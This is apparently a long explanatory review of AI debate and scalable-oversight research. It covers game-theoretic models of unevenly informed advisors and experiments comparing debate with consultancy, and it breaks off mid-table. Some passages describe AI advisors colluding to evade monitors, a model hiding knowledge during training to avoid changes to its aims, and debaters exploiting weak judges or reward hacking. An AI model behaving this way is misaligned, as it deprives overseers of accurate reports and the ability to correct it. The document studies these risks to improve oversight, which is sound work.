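| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.431 | 0.043 |
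| 1 | 0.7 | 0 |

A judge who knows which reviewer has the logs always gets the right answer, even though that reviewer hides them when they hurt its case. If each reviewer is equally likely to have the logs, the judge learns nothing from silence, and the best answer is 0.2, the estimate based on the code alone. So not knowing who is better informed makes the judge less accurate here too, even though both reviewers' aims are known and neither can fake evidence.

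### Who should lose when nobody shows anything

In law, the side with the burden of proof loses if nobody produces further evidence. Suppose the judge holds back any release with at least a 30% chance of a fault. In the example, if neither reviewer produces further evidence, the judge holds the release when *w* is above about 0.65, so the burden is on the reviewer who wants to ship. Below that, the release goes out unless the other reviewer produces alarming evidence.

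In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, Shin (1994) studied an arbitrator who sets compensation using the evidence two sides choose to submit. The arbitrator can check the submissions but not how much each side knows, so silence doesn't prove that a side is hiding something. Shin found a simple decision rule for the arbitrator and showed how it should change with the quality of each side's information.

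Demougin and Fluet work this out for lawsuits over negligence. Both sides have the basic facts, and each may also have further evidence. The court asks whether the defendant was more likely careless than careful, given what it has seen and each side's reasons for hiding evidence. If both sides are equally likely to have further evidence, their reasons for hiding it cancel out, and the court can take the basic facts at face value. Otherwise, the burden of proof tends to fall on the side more likely to have it.

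Their numerical example includes two sets of basic facts that could favor either side once further evidence is added. For each set, the table shows how many times more likely the court is to see only those facts if the defendant was careless than if the defendant was careful. A number above 1 means the defendant loses.

| Who is likelier to have the further evidence | One set of facts | Another set of facts |
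|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 1.72 | 0.90 |
| Plaintiff (80%, against 60% for the defendant) | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Defendant (80%, against 60% for the plaintiff) | 3.10 | 1.15 |

Swapping the 60% and the 80% reverses the verdict on both sets of facts. So a court that knew one side was better informed, but not which one, could not tell from these facts alone who should win. Demougin and Fluet choose rules that give people the best reason to take care, which isn't quite the same as choosing rules that give the most accurate verdict. But the court draws the same kind of inference from silence as the judge does.

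They also show that the court's expectations can be self-fulfilling. A defendant with good evidence will pay the cost of presenting it only if the court holds silence against the defendant, so silence really is suspicious when the court treats it that way and means little otherwise. One remedy is for the court to announce during the case how it will rule if it hears nothing more. An AI judge or a person could easily do the same with two advisors, but would still have to decide which of them should lose.

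In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) finds that hearing two opposed sides is strictly better for an arbitrator than investigating alone, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two sides. This is because the arbitrator can put the burden of proof where it extracts the most information. An earlier 1996 version attributes this advantage to increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in an interested party's information is worth more than the last.

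In the software example, the advantage of hearing both sides depends on knowing which reviewer is informed. A judge who searches for the logs alone and finds them half the time has a regret of 0.05. If one of two opposed reviewers certainly has the logs and the judge knows which one, the regret is 0. If the judge thinks either reviewer is equally likely to have them, the regret is 0.05 again. In both cases, the reviewers' average chance of having the logs is one half, the same as the judge's when searching alone.

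### When the advisors can prove only part of what they know

An advisor often can't prove everything it claims. For example, a reviewer could prove that one test failed by quoting a line of the logs, but could hardly prove that no test failed without taking the judge through all the logs. In *Partial Provability in Communication Games* (1992), Lipman and Seppi show that all the information can come out in equilibrium even if the parties can prove very little. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (1995), they look for rules that lead the judge to the truth without much knowledge of the speakers' aims or strategies. If the judge knows only that the speakers want different things, they need to be able to prove surprisingly little.

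Under one simple rule, the judge accepts a reviewer's claim unless the other reviewer disproves it. If the first reviewer falsely says that no test failed, the second can disprove this by citing one line of the logs. The first reviewer expects this, so it doesn't make false claims.

With nested information, this rule fails for the better-informed advisor's claims. The reviewer with the logs can disprove the code-only reviewer's false claim that no test failed, but the code-only reviewer can't disprove the same claim from the reviewer with the logs. When a reviewer disproves a claim by quoting the logs, the judge learns who has them. If nobody disputes a claim, it might be true, or it might come from the only advisor who knows it is false.

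### A rule that favours the side with more to say

If an advisor with more evidence can make more claims that the judge can verify, the judge could design a contest that measures how much evidence each advisor has to choose from. Heckett and Conitzer (2025) study such contests in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*. In their example, a politician wants to know whether minimum wage increases have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. Two economists who know every historical case argue for opposite answers. The politician has time to check only four examples from each, and both can easily find four.

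The politician could announce an arbitrary preference, such as for countries with seven letters in their names. The length of a country's name has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with more supporting examples is more likely to have some that fit the preference.

The general version of the rule ranks every possible move by each side at random and announces the ranking. Each side makes one move, and the higher-ranked move wins. Both sides do best by playing their highest-ranked available move, whatever the other does, so neither needs to know what the other has. If the side that should win has *m* moves and the other has *n*, the wrong side wins with probability

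*n* / (*m* + *n*).

With 10,000 moves against 100, the wrong side's chance of winning is 1/101. Asking for several pieces of evidence at once greatly magnifies the difference between the two sides. Suppose the economist who is right has 32 supporting examples and the one who is wrong has 8. If each could submit only one example, the wrong side would win 20% of the time. If each move is instead a set of four examples, the sides have 35,960 and 70 possible moves, and the error falls to about 0.2%.

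Heckett and Conitzer prove that when the sides can't see each other's available moves, no rule can guarantee an error below *n*/(2*m*), so random ranking is within a factor of two of the best possible guarantee. If the sides can see each other's moves, a judge can do much better by highlighting a few moves at random, declaring that highlighted moves beat all others, and picking a random winner for each pair of highlighted moves. If one side has ten highlighted moves and the other has one, the chance that none of the ten beats the other side's highlighted move is 1 in 1,024. In the economists' example, this rule picks the wrong side less than 0.0035% of the time.

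The argument for this second rule requires only that the side that should win knows the other's moves. A better-informed advisor meets this requirement if it knows what the other has read, even though the other doesn't know what the better-informed one has read. So the judge can use the stronger rule for nested advisors.

More moves don't always help, though. In another of Heckett and Conitzer's examples, each side has one move in a game like rock-paper-scissors. The side that should win always holds the move that beats the other's, and a perfect rule exists. If the side that should win gets all three moves instead, its moves no longer reveal what the other side holds, and every rule errs at least one time in six. Finding out whether a game has a perfect rule is also NP-hard.

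The contest has two weaknesses as a way to identify a better-informed advisor. It counts pieces of evidence without weighing them, so a reviewer with hundreds of trivial findings from the code could beat one with a single decisive line from the logs. It also identifies the advisor with more evidence, whether or not that advisor is honest. In the economists' case, the facts limit what each side can show, so the side with more examples should win. But a reviewer who has read everything could win by quoting harmless lines, then give the judge a false answer about the release.

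### Debate theory gives both debaters the same knowledge

The theory of AI debate relies on an opponent to expose dishonesty. In OpenAI's 2018 proposal, a wrong argument must contain a bad step, and the opponent can point to it, which narrows the dispute to a claim the judge can check. Later protocols, such as doubly efficient debate, reduce the computation the honest debater needs.

The opponent must therefore be able to find the bad step. The 2018 paper proposed using the same model for both debaters, which makes them equally capable. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, make the assumption explicit by modeling two debaters who both see the whole state of the world. The debaters pick answers and take turns making arguments, and then the judge checks one fact. Their paper mentions debaters who see only part of the world as a possible extension.

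In the simplest version of the debate model, each argument reveals one true fact, and the judge updates correctly on every fact revealed. If each debater has at least as many turns as there are facts that the answer depends on, the debate leads to the truth, because either debater can reveal all of those facts alone.

Suppose a release has a fault if an odd number of three settings are switched on, and each is equally likely to be on or off. If each debater has two turns, a debater who benefits from the judge's uncertainty can stall by revealing irrelevant facts. The other can reveal only two of the settings, which leaves the judge's estimate of a fault at 50%. With three turns each, the other debater can reveal all three settings, so stalling no longer works.

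The guarantee holds only when the debater who knows enough is defending the correct answer. Suppose one debater knows all three settings and the other knows only two. If the better-informed debater is defending the correct answer, it can still reveal all three. If it is defending the wrong answer, the other debater can't reveal the third setting, however many turns it has, and the judge stays at 50%.

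### What debate adds when models know different things

In *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, Young (2026) drops the assumption that both models know the same things. Young then asks how much debate can gain over reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a single model learns by judging its own outputs against written principles. Young represents what each model knows as a subspace, a flat region such as a line or a plane through the centre of a larger space. An arrow of length 1 represents what the principles reward, and a model's best score is the length of the shadow this arrow casts on its subspace. Two models that debate well can reach anything in their combined subspace.

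Call the better model's score *K*. Let η be the length of the part of the rewarded direction that the other model adds, outside the better model's subspace. By Pythagoras' theorem, the best score the two can reach together is √(*K*² + η²), so the gain from debate is

√(*K*² + η²) − *K*.

If *K* is 0.8 and η is 0.2, the gain is only about 0.025. If η is 0.6, the gain is 0.2, so tripling η raises the gain about eightfold. The gain is roughly η²/(2*K*) when η is small compared with *K*, and close to η when η is much larger. Two models with the same knowledge have an η of 0 and gain nothing from debate. On this account, using two copies of one model, which the 2018 paper counted as convenient, removes the benefit.

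Nested information gives the same zero. If the better model's subspace contains the other's, the combined subspace is just the better model's own, and the two can't score higher together than the better model can alone. (Young assumes subspaces of equal dimension for simplicity, in which case one can contain the other only if they are identical, but says that the framework extends to unequal dimensions. The zero follows directly from how Young defines the gain.)

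Debate between nested advisors is still valuable if it helps a real judge identify the better-informed one. Young compares debate with the better model, but a judge who doesn't know which model is better can't simply use it. If the models score 0.8 and 0.5, picking one at random gives 0.65 on average, so identifying the better one adds 0.15. The formula leaves out this gain. Young also assumes that the judge scores every output perfectly, but such a judge would see at once which model's answer was better.

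Young distinguishes three cases. With shared knowledge, both models can reach the best answer and debate adds nothing. With one-sided knowledge, only one model knows the better answer. With compositional knowledge, the best answer requires combining knowledge from both.

In Young's example of the one-sided case, each model has information the other lacks, even though "one-sided" suggests nested information. The models share one direction, and each also has a private one. The rewarded direction points halfway between the two private ones, so each model scores 0.707 alone and the two score 1 together. If the rewarded direction had involved only the shared direction and one model's private one, that model would have scored 1 alone, and the gain from debate would have been 0.

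As with nested subspaces, the gain is zero whenever one model alone knows everything relevant that the pair knows. Young's result that debate helps in the one-sided case therefore depends on each model knowing something relevant that the other doesn't. It doesn't establish whether a judge can get the truth from an advisor who has all the evidence and doesn't want to share it.

In the compositional case, Young finds that too strong an incentive to win can stop the models from combining what they know. Each model can either contribute its private knowledge or earn a bonus λ by arguing only for its own position. Suppose one model moves first, and the answer is worth 1 if both contribute, 0.2 if only one does and 0.6 if neither does. Both contribute if λ is below 0.4, the difference between 1 and 0.6. If λ is between 0.4 and 0.8, the second model would still contribute if the first did, but the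 first does better by arguing for its own position. Above 0.8, neither contributes.

Each advisor may know only part of the answer, as when one reviewer has read the client's code and the other the server's. A judge who rewards the winner then encourages each to expose the other's mistakes, but can also stop them from working out the answer together. Nested advisors don't have this problem, since one of them already knows everything the other does.

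Young also models debates in which one model gradually learns from another. If the other model shares honestly, the number of useful rounds is at most the number of separate things that only it knows. If it withholds some of this knowledge each round, the debate takes longer, and if it withholds everything relevant, the first model learns nothing useful. Young expects short debates to be enough for models fine-tuned from the same base model, because they differ in few ways.

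### Advisors with different biases

In research on cheap talk, advisors with different biases often keep each other honest, but usually when every advisor knows the truth. Valsecchi describes a model by Krishna and Morgan in which two perfectly informed experts speak in turn. They never reveal everything, but the judge always gains from hearing both if their biases point in opposite directions. Battaglini showed that two perfectly informed experts can reveal everything, however biased they are, if the question has several dimensions. Roughly, the judge asks each expert only about aspects on which its bias gives it no reason to lie. In a later model where experts observe the truth with independent errors, Battaglini found that they cannot reveal everything, however many experts there are.

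When two advisors have seen the same evidence, the judge can also compare their accounts. *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou, 2021) studies two experts who choose what to investigate and then report to a decision-maker. If they choose the same investigation, any difference between their reports proves that one of them lied, but not which one. So the decision-maker needs to respond to differences in a way that ensures neither expert gains by lying, whatever they found.

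Atakan and colleagues give an example in which the evidence supports a probability of either 0.3 or 0.6, and a single expert would have a reason to report the wrong one. With two experts, the decision-maker acts on the reports if they match. If they conflict, the decision-maker takes an action suited to a probability of 0.4, which both experts like less than the result of telling the truth. The researchers prove that such a response always exists if the experts have the same preferences and have chosen the investigation that suits them best, but it may not exist for other investigations. If the experts' information is uncorrelated, comparing their reports can't reveal a lie.

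For nested advisors, this kind of check covers only what both have seen. The judge can ask both reviewers what the code alone supports, and if their answers differ, at least one is lying or mistaken. But only one reviewer can say what is in the logs, which could change the answer.

### Advisors that work together

Collusion is a greater risk if the judge doesn't expect it. Suppose exactly one of the two reviewers has the logs, as before, but both want the release to ship. Whoever has the logs hides them only if they support 0.7. A judge who knew what both reviewers wanted would answer 0.7 whenever nobody showed the logs, even without knowing which reviewer had them. A judge who thought the reviewers were opposed, and equally likely to have the logs, would wrongly answer 0.2.

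AI advisors may be better than people at this kind of cooperation. AISI's agenda notes that AI systems may be able to show each other parts of their code or reasoning, which would make their promises more credible. They might also coordinate without communicating, in ways that people wouldn't expect and would find harder to detect. Safety methods in which one model monitors another rely on the models being independent, but the agenda leaves open exactly what independence should mean.

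Training gives an AI advisor another reason to hide what it knows. In most economic models, an expert's aims are fixed, but developers can change an AI system's aims in response to what it says. A system that knows it is in training may therefore want to avoid answers that would lead to such a change. How this affects debate is one of the open problems AISI lists. Another is whether limiting the form of an advisor's messages could get more information out of one that wants to deceive.

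If the system that runs the AI agents keeps a reliable record of the files each one opened, a judge can learn which advisor opened the logs without asking, and can then treat that advisor's silence about them as evidence. Courts rarely have this advantage over witnesses. The record doesn't cover what a model learned in training, and it shows only that the model had access to the logs, not that it understood them.

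## How well do judges do when both advisors know more than they do?

Most debate experiments follow the theory and give both debaters the same knowledge. The judge knows less, either because the experimenters hide a text from the judge or because the judge is a weaker model or a person with no training in the subject. These experiments test whether a judge can learn anything from advisors who argue to win, but they can't test whether the judge picks out the better-informed advisor.

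### A story the judge can't read

Michael and colleagues introduced the hidden-text design in 2023. Their debaters, mostly people, had read a long story and argued about it in front of a judge who hadn't. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) report in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that debate worked with strong human debaters but not when GPT-4 replaced them.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) then got a clear gain with language models as debaters. They asked judges questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words, offering the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, by now a very old model, each defended one answer for three rounds. The model wrote 16 drafts of every argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive. A program marked each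 quotation that matched the story word for word, and the experimenters told judges to trust only those. In consultancy, a single copy defended the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. It could write twice as much per argument, so the judge read about the same amount as in debate.

| Judge | Alone | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% |
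| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The 89% comes from a different group of readers. For the model judge, debate closed about 62% of the gap between answering without the story and answering with it. People who could question the debaters between rounds did no better than people who only read the transcript. When a human judge got a debate wrong, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly.

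Much of this result comes from the quotations. Model judges did best when debaters could only quote, and worse when debaters could argue but not quote, since a debater defending the wrong answer can then invent a different story. So the debaters may have helped mainly by finding the right passage, which is useful but narrower than helping a judge evaluate an argument.

### Persuasive debaters and persuasive consultants

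Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament among 20 debaters, which they made from four language models by varying how many drafts or rounds of criticism went into each argument. They gave the debaters Elo ratings, as in chess. A debater with rating *E*₁ beats one with rating *E*₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)),

so a lead of 200 points means winning 76% of the time. Each debater got one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. Debaters were more persuasive when they had the right answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. When the experimenters then matched each debater against a copy of itself, judges were more accurate with the more persuasive debaters.

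Consultancy went the other way: the more persuasive the consultant, the less accurate the judge. Some of this is arithmetic. Let *c* be the share of right consultants the judge believes, and *w* the share of wrong ones. Half of all consultants are wrong, so the judge's accuracy is

(*c* + 1 − *w*) / 2.

A consultant who always persuades the judge makes *c* and *w* both 1, which leaves an accuracy of 50%. Persuasiveness helps only if it raises *c* more than *w*. Khan and colleagues suspect that it raised *w* more because developers train these models to be honest. The models already argued well for right answers, so most of the room for improvement was in arguing for wrong ones.

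A newer version of the image experiment from OpenAI's debate proposal shows the same decline when consultants search for the most persuasive evidence. The judge is a small classifier that sees 4 of an image's 36 squares. A consultant names what is in the image and picks all four squares. In debate, an opponent picks two of the four. The advisors are search programs, so the experimenters can set their strength, from choosing squares at random to choosing the best possible ones.

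When the judge had learned from random squares, the strongest consultant named the right object less often than the weakest, by 3 to 23 percentage points across six sets of images. It had found rare combinations of squares that fool the judge. Debate's accuracy stayed about the same as the advisors got stronger, because the opponent's squares kept the first advisor from reaching those combinations. But debate was barely more accurate than averaging the judge's answers over random squares. Its advantage over consultancy also disappeared when the judge could see what the advisors claimed and had learned from squares that advisors choose. On handwritten digits, consultancy and the best versions of debate then both reached about 94% accuracy.

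This is a toy problem, and four random squares of a digit are far more informative than four random lines of a novel. Still, it suggests that debate's lead over consultancy may come partly from judges who don't account for how an advisor selects evidence.

### Tasks where nothing is hidden

An advisor can also know more than the judge because it is a more capable model. Kenton and colleagues therefore tested nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones.

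Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. The comparison with a judge who just answers the question alone is much less favourable:

| Judge | Debate against answering alone, hidden text | Debate against answering alone, nothing hidden (text tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

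Even on the hidden-text tasks, judges did better when they could read the text than with any debate about it. More persuasive debaters raised judges' accuracy, but less than in Khan and colleagues' experiment, and mostly where the judge needed them for information.

Kenton and colleagues consider the middle two rows of the table the best guide, because the weakest judge may not be able to follow a debate and the strongest gains nothing from advisors that are copies of itself. They also suspect that judging a debate is an unfamiliar task for models trained largely to answer questions directly. That could be true, but it doesn't help anyone who has to use such a model as it is.

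### What should debate be compared with?

Kenton and colleagues concede that assigned consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat. An advisor that argues for the wrong answer half the time is a poor model of one that usually believes what it says. The argument for using it is that it represents a worst case of training on human feedback, in which raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones. It also gives the experimenters as many examples of bad advice as good.

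Open consultancy, in which the advisor picks its own answer, is a harder baseline. If the consultant is right with probability *r*, the judge's accuracy is

*r* × *c* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *w*).

A judge who always agrees with the consultant has an accuracy of *r*. To do better than that, the judge needs

(1 − *w*) / (1 − *c*) > *r* / (1 − *r*).

The left side is how many times as often the judge rejects a wrong answer as a right one.

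| How often the consultant is right | Accuracy from always agreeing | How many times as often the judge must reject wrong answers as right ones |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 75% | 3 |
| 88% | 88% | 7.3 |
| 95% | 95% | 19 |

Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate, where one debater defends its own answer and the other has to oppose it. The model's own answer was right on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions. On hidden-text questions, judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both, while weaker judges were more accurate in open consultancy.

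However, judges caught the model's wrong answers far more often in debate. They also rejected more of its right answers. Which protocol is better depends on what the judge is for. Someone who wants one answer today may reasonably prefer the protocol with the higher average. A developer who trains a model on the judge's verdicts has more reason to prefer debate, since a judge who agrees with everything rewards the model's mistakes as well as its right answers.

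Recchia, Mangat and colleagues argue in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) that open consultancy should become a standard baseline. They knew of no published test in which any oversight protocol had beaten it with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant. The longer version of their study, *Confirmation bias* (2025), adds that the usual tests are still too easy. When Fabien Roger introduced open consultancy in 2024, he meant a consultant that had been rewarded in training for convincing the judge. Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Recchia and colleagues trained such a consultant.

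### Contested claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested human judges who already had opinions about COVID-19, 34 with mainstream beliefs and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed whether specific factual claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The advisors were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources. In each of 448 debates and 448 consultancies, the judge gave an answer before the first round and again after the third. The consultant's position was right about half the time.

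Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among judges with mainstream beliefs, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% with debate but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% with consultancy. Sceptics improved under both protocols, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Judges' stated confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy after debate, with an average squared loss of 0.231, compared with 0.335 after consultancy.

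The consultancy results depend heavily on whether the consultant was right:

| Consultant | Sessions | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and agreed with the judge | 135 | 100% | 89.6% |
| Right, and disagreed | 83 | 0% | 74.7% |
| Wrong, and agreed with the judge | 90 | 0% | 18.9% |
| Wrong, and disagreed | 140 | 100% | 49.3% |

A wrong consultant talked judges out of the right answer about half the time. Pooling the rows, judges ended up right in 84% of sessions with a right consultant and 37% of sessions with a wrong one. These numbers make it possible to estimate how a more reliable consultant would have done. With a consultant that is right 70% of the time, the judges' accuracy would be

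0.7 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.37 ≈ 0.70,

which is the same as in debate, and also the same as believing the consultant every time. With a consultant that is right 90% of the time, judges would reach 79%. Always believing it would give 90%.

This estimate is rough, because people would presumably trust a consultant more if they knew its record, and the claims a good model gets wrong are likely to be the hard ones. But it shows how much debate's ten-point lead depends on the choice of baseline.

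### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses open consultancy as its baseline and hides nothing from the judge. A model called the proposer solves a programming or logic problem and defends its solution. In debate, a second copy of the model, the critic, decides for itself whether the solution is right and argues for that view. The judge, a weaker model, then labels the solution correct or incorrect, as it would to produce a reward in training.

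The judge's score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the labels "correct" and "incorrect". F1 for "correct" is the harmonic mean of the share of solutions judged correct that were correct and the share of correct solutions that were judged correct. F1 for "incorrect" is calculated the same way. Macro-F1 gives a low score to a judge who just agrees with the proposer, even when accuracy is high. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 0.41.

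The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking, among the verdicts it got right.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from debate (points of macro-F1) | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
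| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. In the last two rows, the critic was no better than a judge who saw only the solution. Those judges also checked less when they had a critic, and tended to summarize its opinion as if it were a witness statement. In the first three rows, the judge ended up about as accurate as the critic.

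*When does debate help a weak judge?*, an online write-up by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, gives an example of each outcome. One problem asked for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The proposer's program treated any *s* of at least *n* as possible, but the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and approved the program. When a critic pointed out that the program must fail for *n* = 3 and *s* = 3 because the smallest sum is 5, the judge worked this out for itself and rejected the program.

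In the failed case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong output for *n* = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, responded with a table of checks in which it wrongly claimed that the program had a special case for zero, and it dismissed the objection with high confidence.

Debate mostly helped judges reject wrong solutions. On the three pairs that gained, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected right ones about as often as before. Nearly all the gain came from the critic's first message. Without the rebuttals, judges gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time, so a judge could save the cost of the later rounds. (Rebuttals might still be useful in training, which this experiment didn't test.)

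Five pairs are too few to establish the two conditions as a general rule. The same two pairs failed both conditions, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The three pairs that gained from debate were also the most capable, which may explain their gains. The result for Qwen3.5-122B also depends on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the judge did better in consultancy and the gain from debate halved to 7.3 points.

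### People changed their minds, and most models didn't

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human and model judges on the same questions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known developments in science and technology. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in each pair, and judges chose between them before and after the debate. They selected the human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic.

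| Judge | Protocol | Right before | Right after | Statistically clear change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Debate | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | Debate | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
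| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The title overstates the contrast. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to gain, and even after its accuracy fell, Claude Sonnet 4 was far more accurate than the people. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, as it does when the story is hidden from the judge. People did become more accurate, but they were still wrong about two times in five on questions with only two possible answers.

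The experimenters also told models to adopt a true or a false belief about each topic. Under these instructions, debate raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50% to 60% and of GPT-4o from 54% to 61%, but did little to improve GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4. It's unclear what this measures, because the prompt asked models both to stay loyal to the assigned belief and to be open to good arguments.

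Several judges can do better than one. Combining people's answers after a debate in a confidence-weighted vote raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate added nothing. Panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 tended to follow the majority whether or not it was right. In panels of three, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. Panels of different models reversed this pattern, although with three judges the difference between the two kinds of panel could have been due to chance.

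Like most of the research, this study prompts existing models to debate rather than training them to do it. Carro and colleagues mention two 2026 experiments that trained models to debate. In one, training with a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate training led to less reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the reward) than ordinary training on AI feedback.

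### Judges who already trust the advisor

A judge who knows that an advisor is usually right may stop looking for its mistakes. Recchia and colleagues gave 106 people 48 questions each, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. People first gave their own estimate, then saw GPT-4's answer with a warning that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI tools.

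GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After their research, people were right on 73% to 74%, so they would have done at least as well by always agreeing with it. Their confidence in its answer rose when they read it and again after the research, even when the answer was wrong. Their written comments suggest this was because they searched for something that contradicted the AI, found nothing, and took this as confirmation, although a beginner in a specialist subject will often miss the contradiction.

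Half of the participants also got a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research, but the lists didn't help. Experts reviewed the lists that went with GPT-4's wrong answers and thought only 39% of the questions would lead a beginner towards the truth.

Hearing both sides had a more mixed effect in an earlier experiment, where 192 people talked to the weaker GPT-3.5. The half who first read the model's arguments for each of the two answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the rest and 75% for the model's own answers. On questions that the model got wrong, people who had read both sides were clearly more accurate than the others. This matches Kenton and colleagues' finding that opposition helps most when the advisor is mistaken, but again, always accepting the model's answer would have been more accurate overall.

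Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On the general knowledge questions, people who ended up with the right answer had shorter conversations with the model (4.5 messages) than people who ended up with the wrong one (5.6). This is consistent with people answering for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model.

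Suppose a judge knows the answers to 20% of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, which makes them right 60% of the time. An advisor is right on 75% of questions, including 75% of those the judge doesn't know. If the judge uses the advisor's answers on the questions they don't know, the pair will be right on 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80% of questions, without either evaluating what the other said. If the advisor's 75% already included everything the judge knew, the pair would get 75%, no better than the advisor alone. So this kind of teamwork stops helping exactly when the advisor's information includes the judge's.

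### If the debaters had read different things

In the hidden-story experiments, when a quotation goes unanswered, that is evidence that it isn't misleading. The opponent has read the same story and could have quoted any passage that changed how the quotation should be read. A judge can't reason this way about the two software reviewers, since only one of them has the logs.

The judge's accuracy also depends on which side the better-informed debater is on. Khan and colleagues matched strong debaters against weak ones, but all of them had read the story. Suppose, for illustration, that defending the right answer adds 200 Elo points to a debater's rating, so that the judge is right 76% of the time when the debaters are equally informed, and that having extra evidence adds another 200. The judge will then be right 91% of the time when the better-informed debater defends the right answer and 50%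 of the time when it defends the wrong one. If both cases are equally common, the average is about 70%. An experiment with equally informed debaters would measure 76% and miss the cases where accuracy falls to 50%.

Elasky and colleagues' first condition is more encouraging because it compares the critic with the judge rather than with the proposer. A critic that knows less than the proposer may still know more than the judge. For example, the code-only reviewer could catch the other reviewer misreading the code, but not misreporting the logs.

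## What happens when one advisor is stronger or better informed than the other?

In a debate, the less-informed advisor has to keep defending its answer even after the other has shown that answer to be wrong. It might be better to let advisors change their answers. If the less-informed one switches to the other's answer, the judge gets a single, better answer and doesn't have to choose. In experiments with models of unequal strength, the weaker model often switches, but the stronger one often does too.

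### Disagreement resolution

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replace debate with a procedure for two consultants who start with different answers:

1. Each consultant answers a multiple-choice question and explains its reasoning.
2. Each reads the other's reasoning, lists the points on which they conflict, and says who has the stronger argument on each.
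3. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree, for up to five turns.
5. The judge reads their final answers and reasoning, and decides.

Step 2 is meant to find the crux, the claim the disagreement depends on. For example, one question asks for an intermediate result in making 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7. Claude Sonnet 4 answers 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o answers 6, but the only calculation it gives for 24 is 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out a 7. A judge who could not have solved the puzzle can still find this error by counting the numbers used.

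In each turn, a consultant makes one of four moves:

| Answer at the start of the turn | Keeps it | Adopts the other answer |
|---|---|---|
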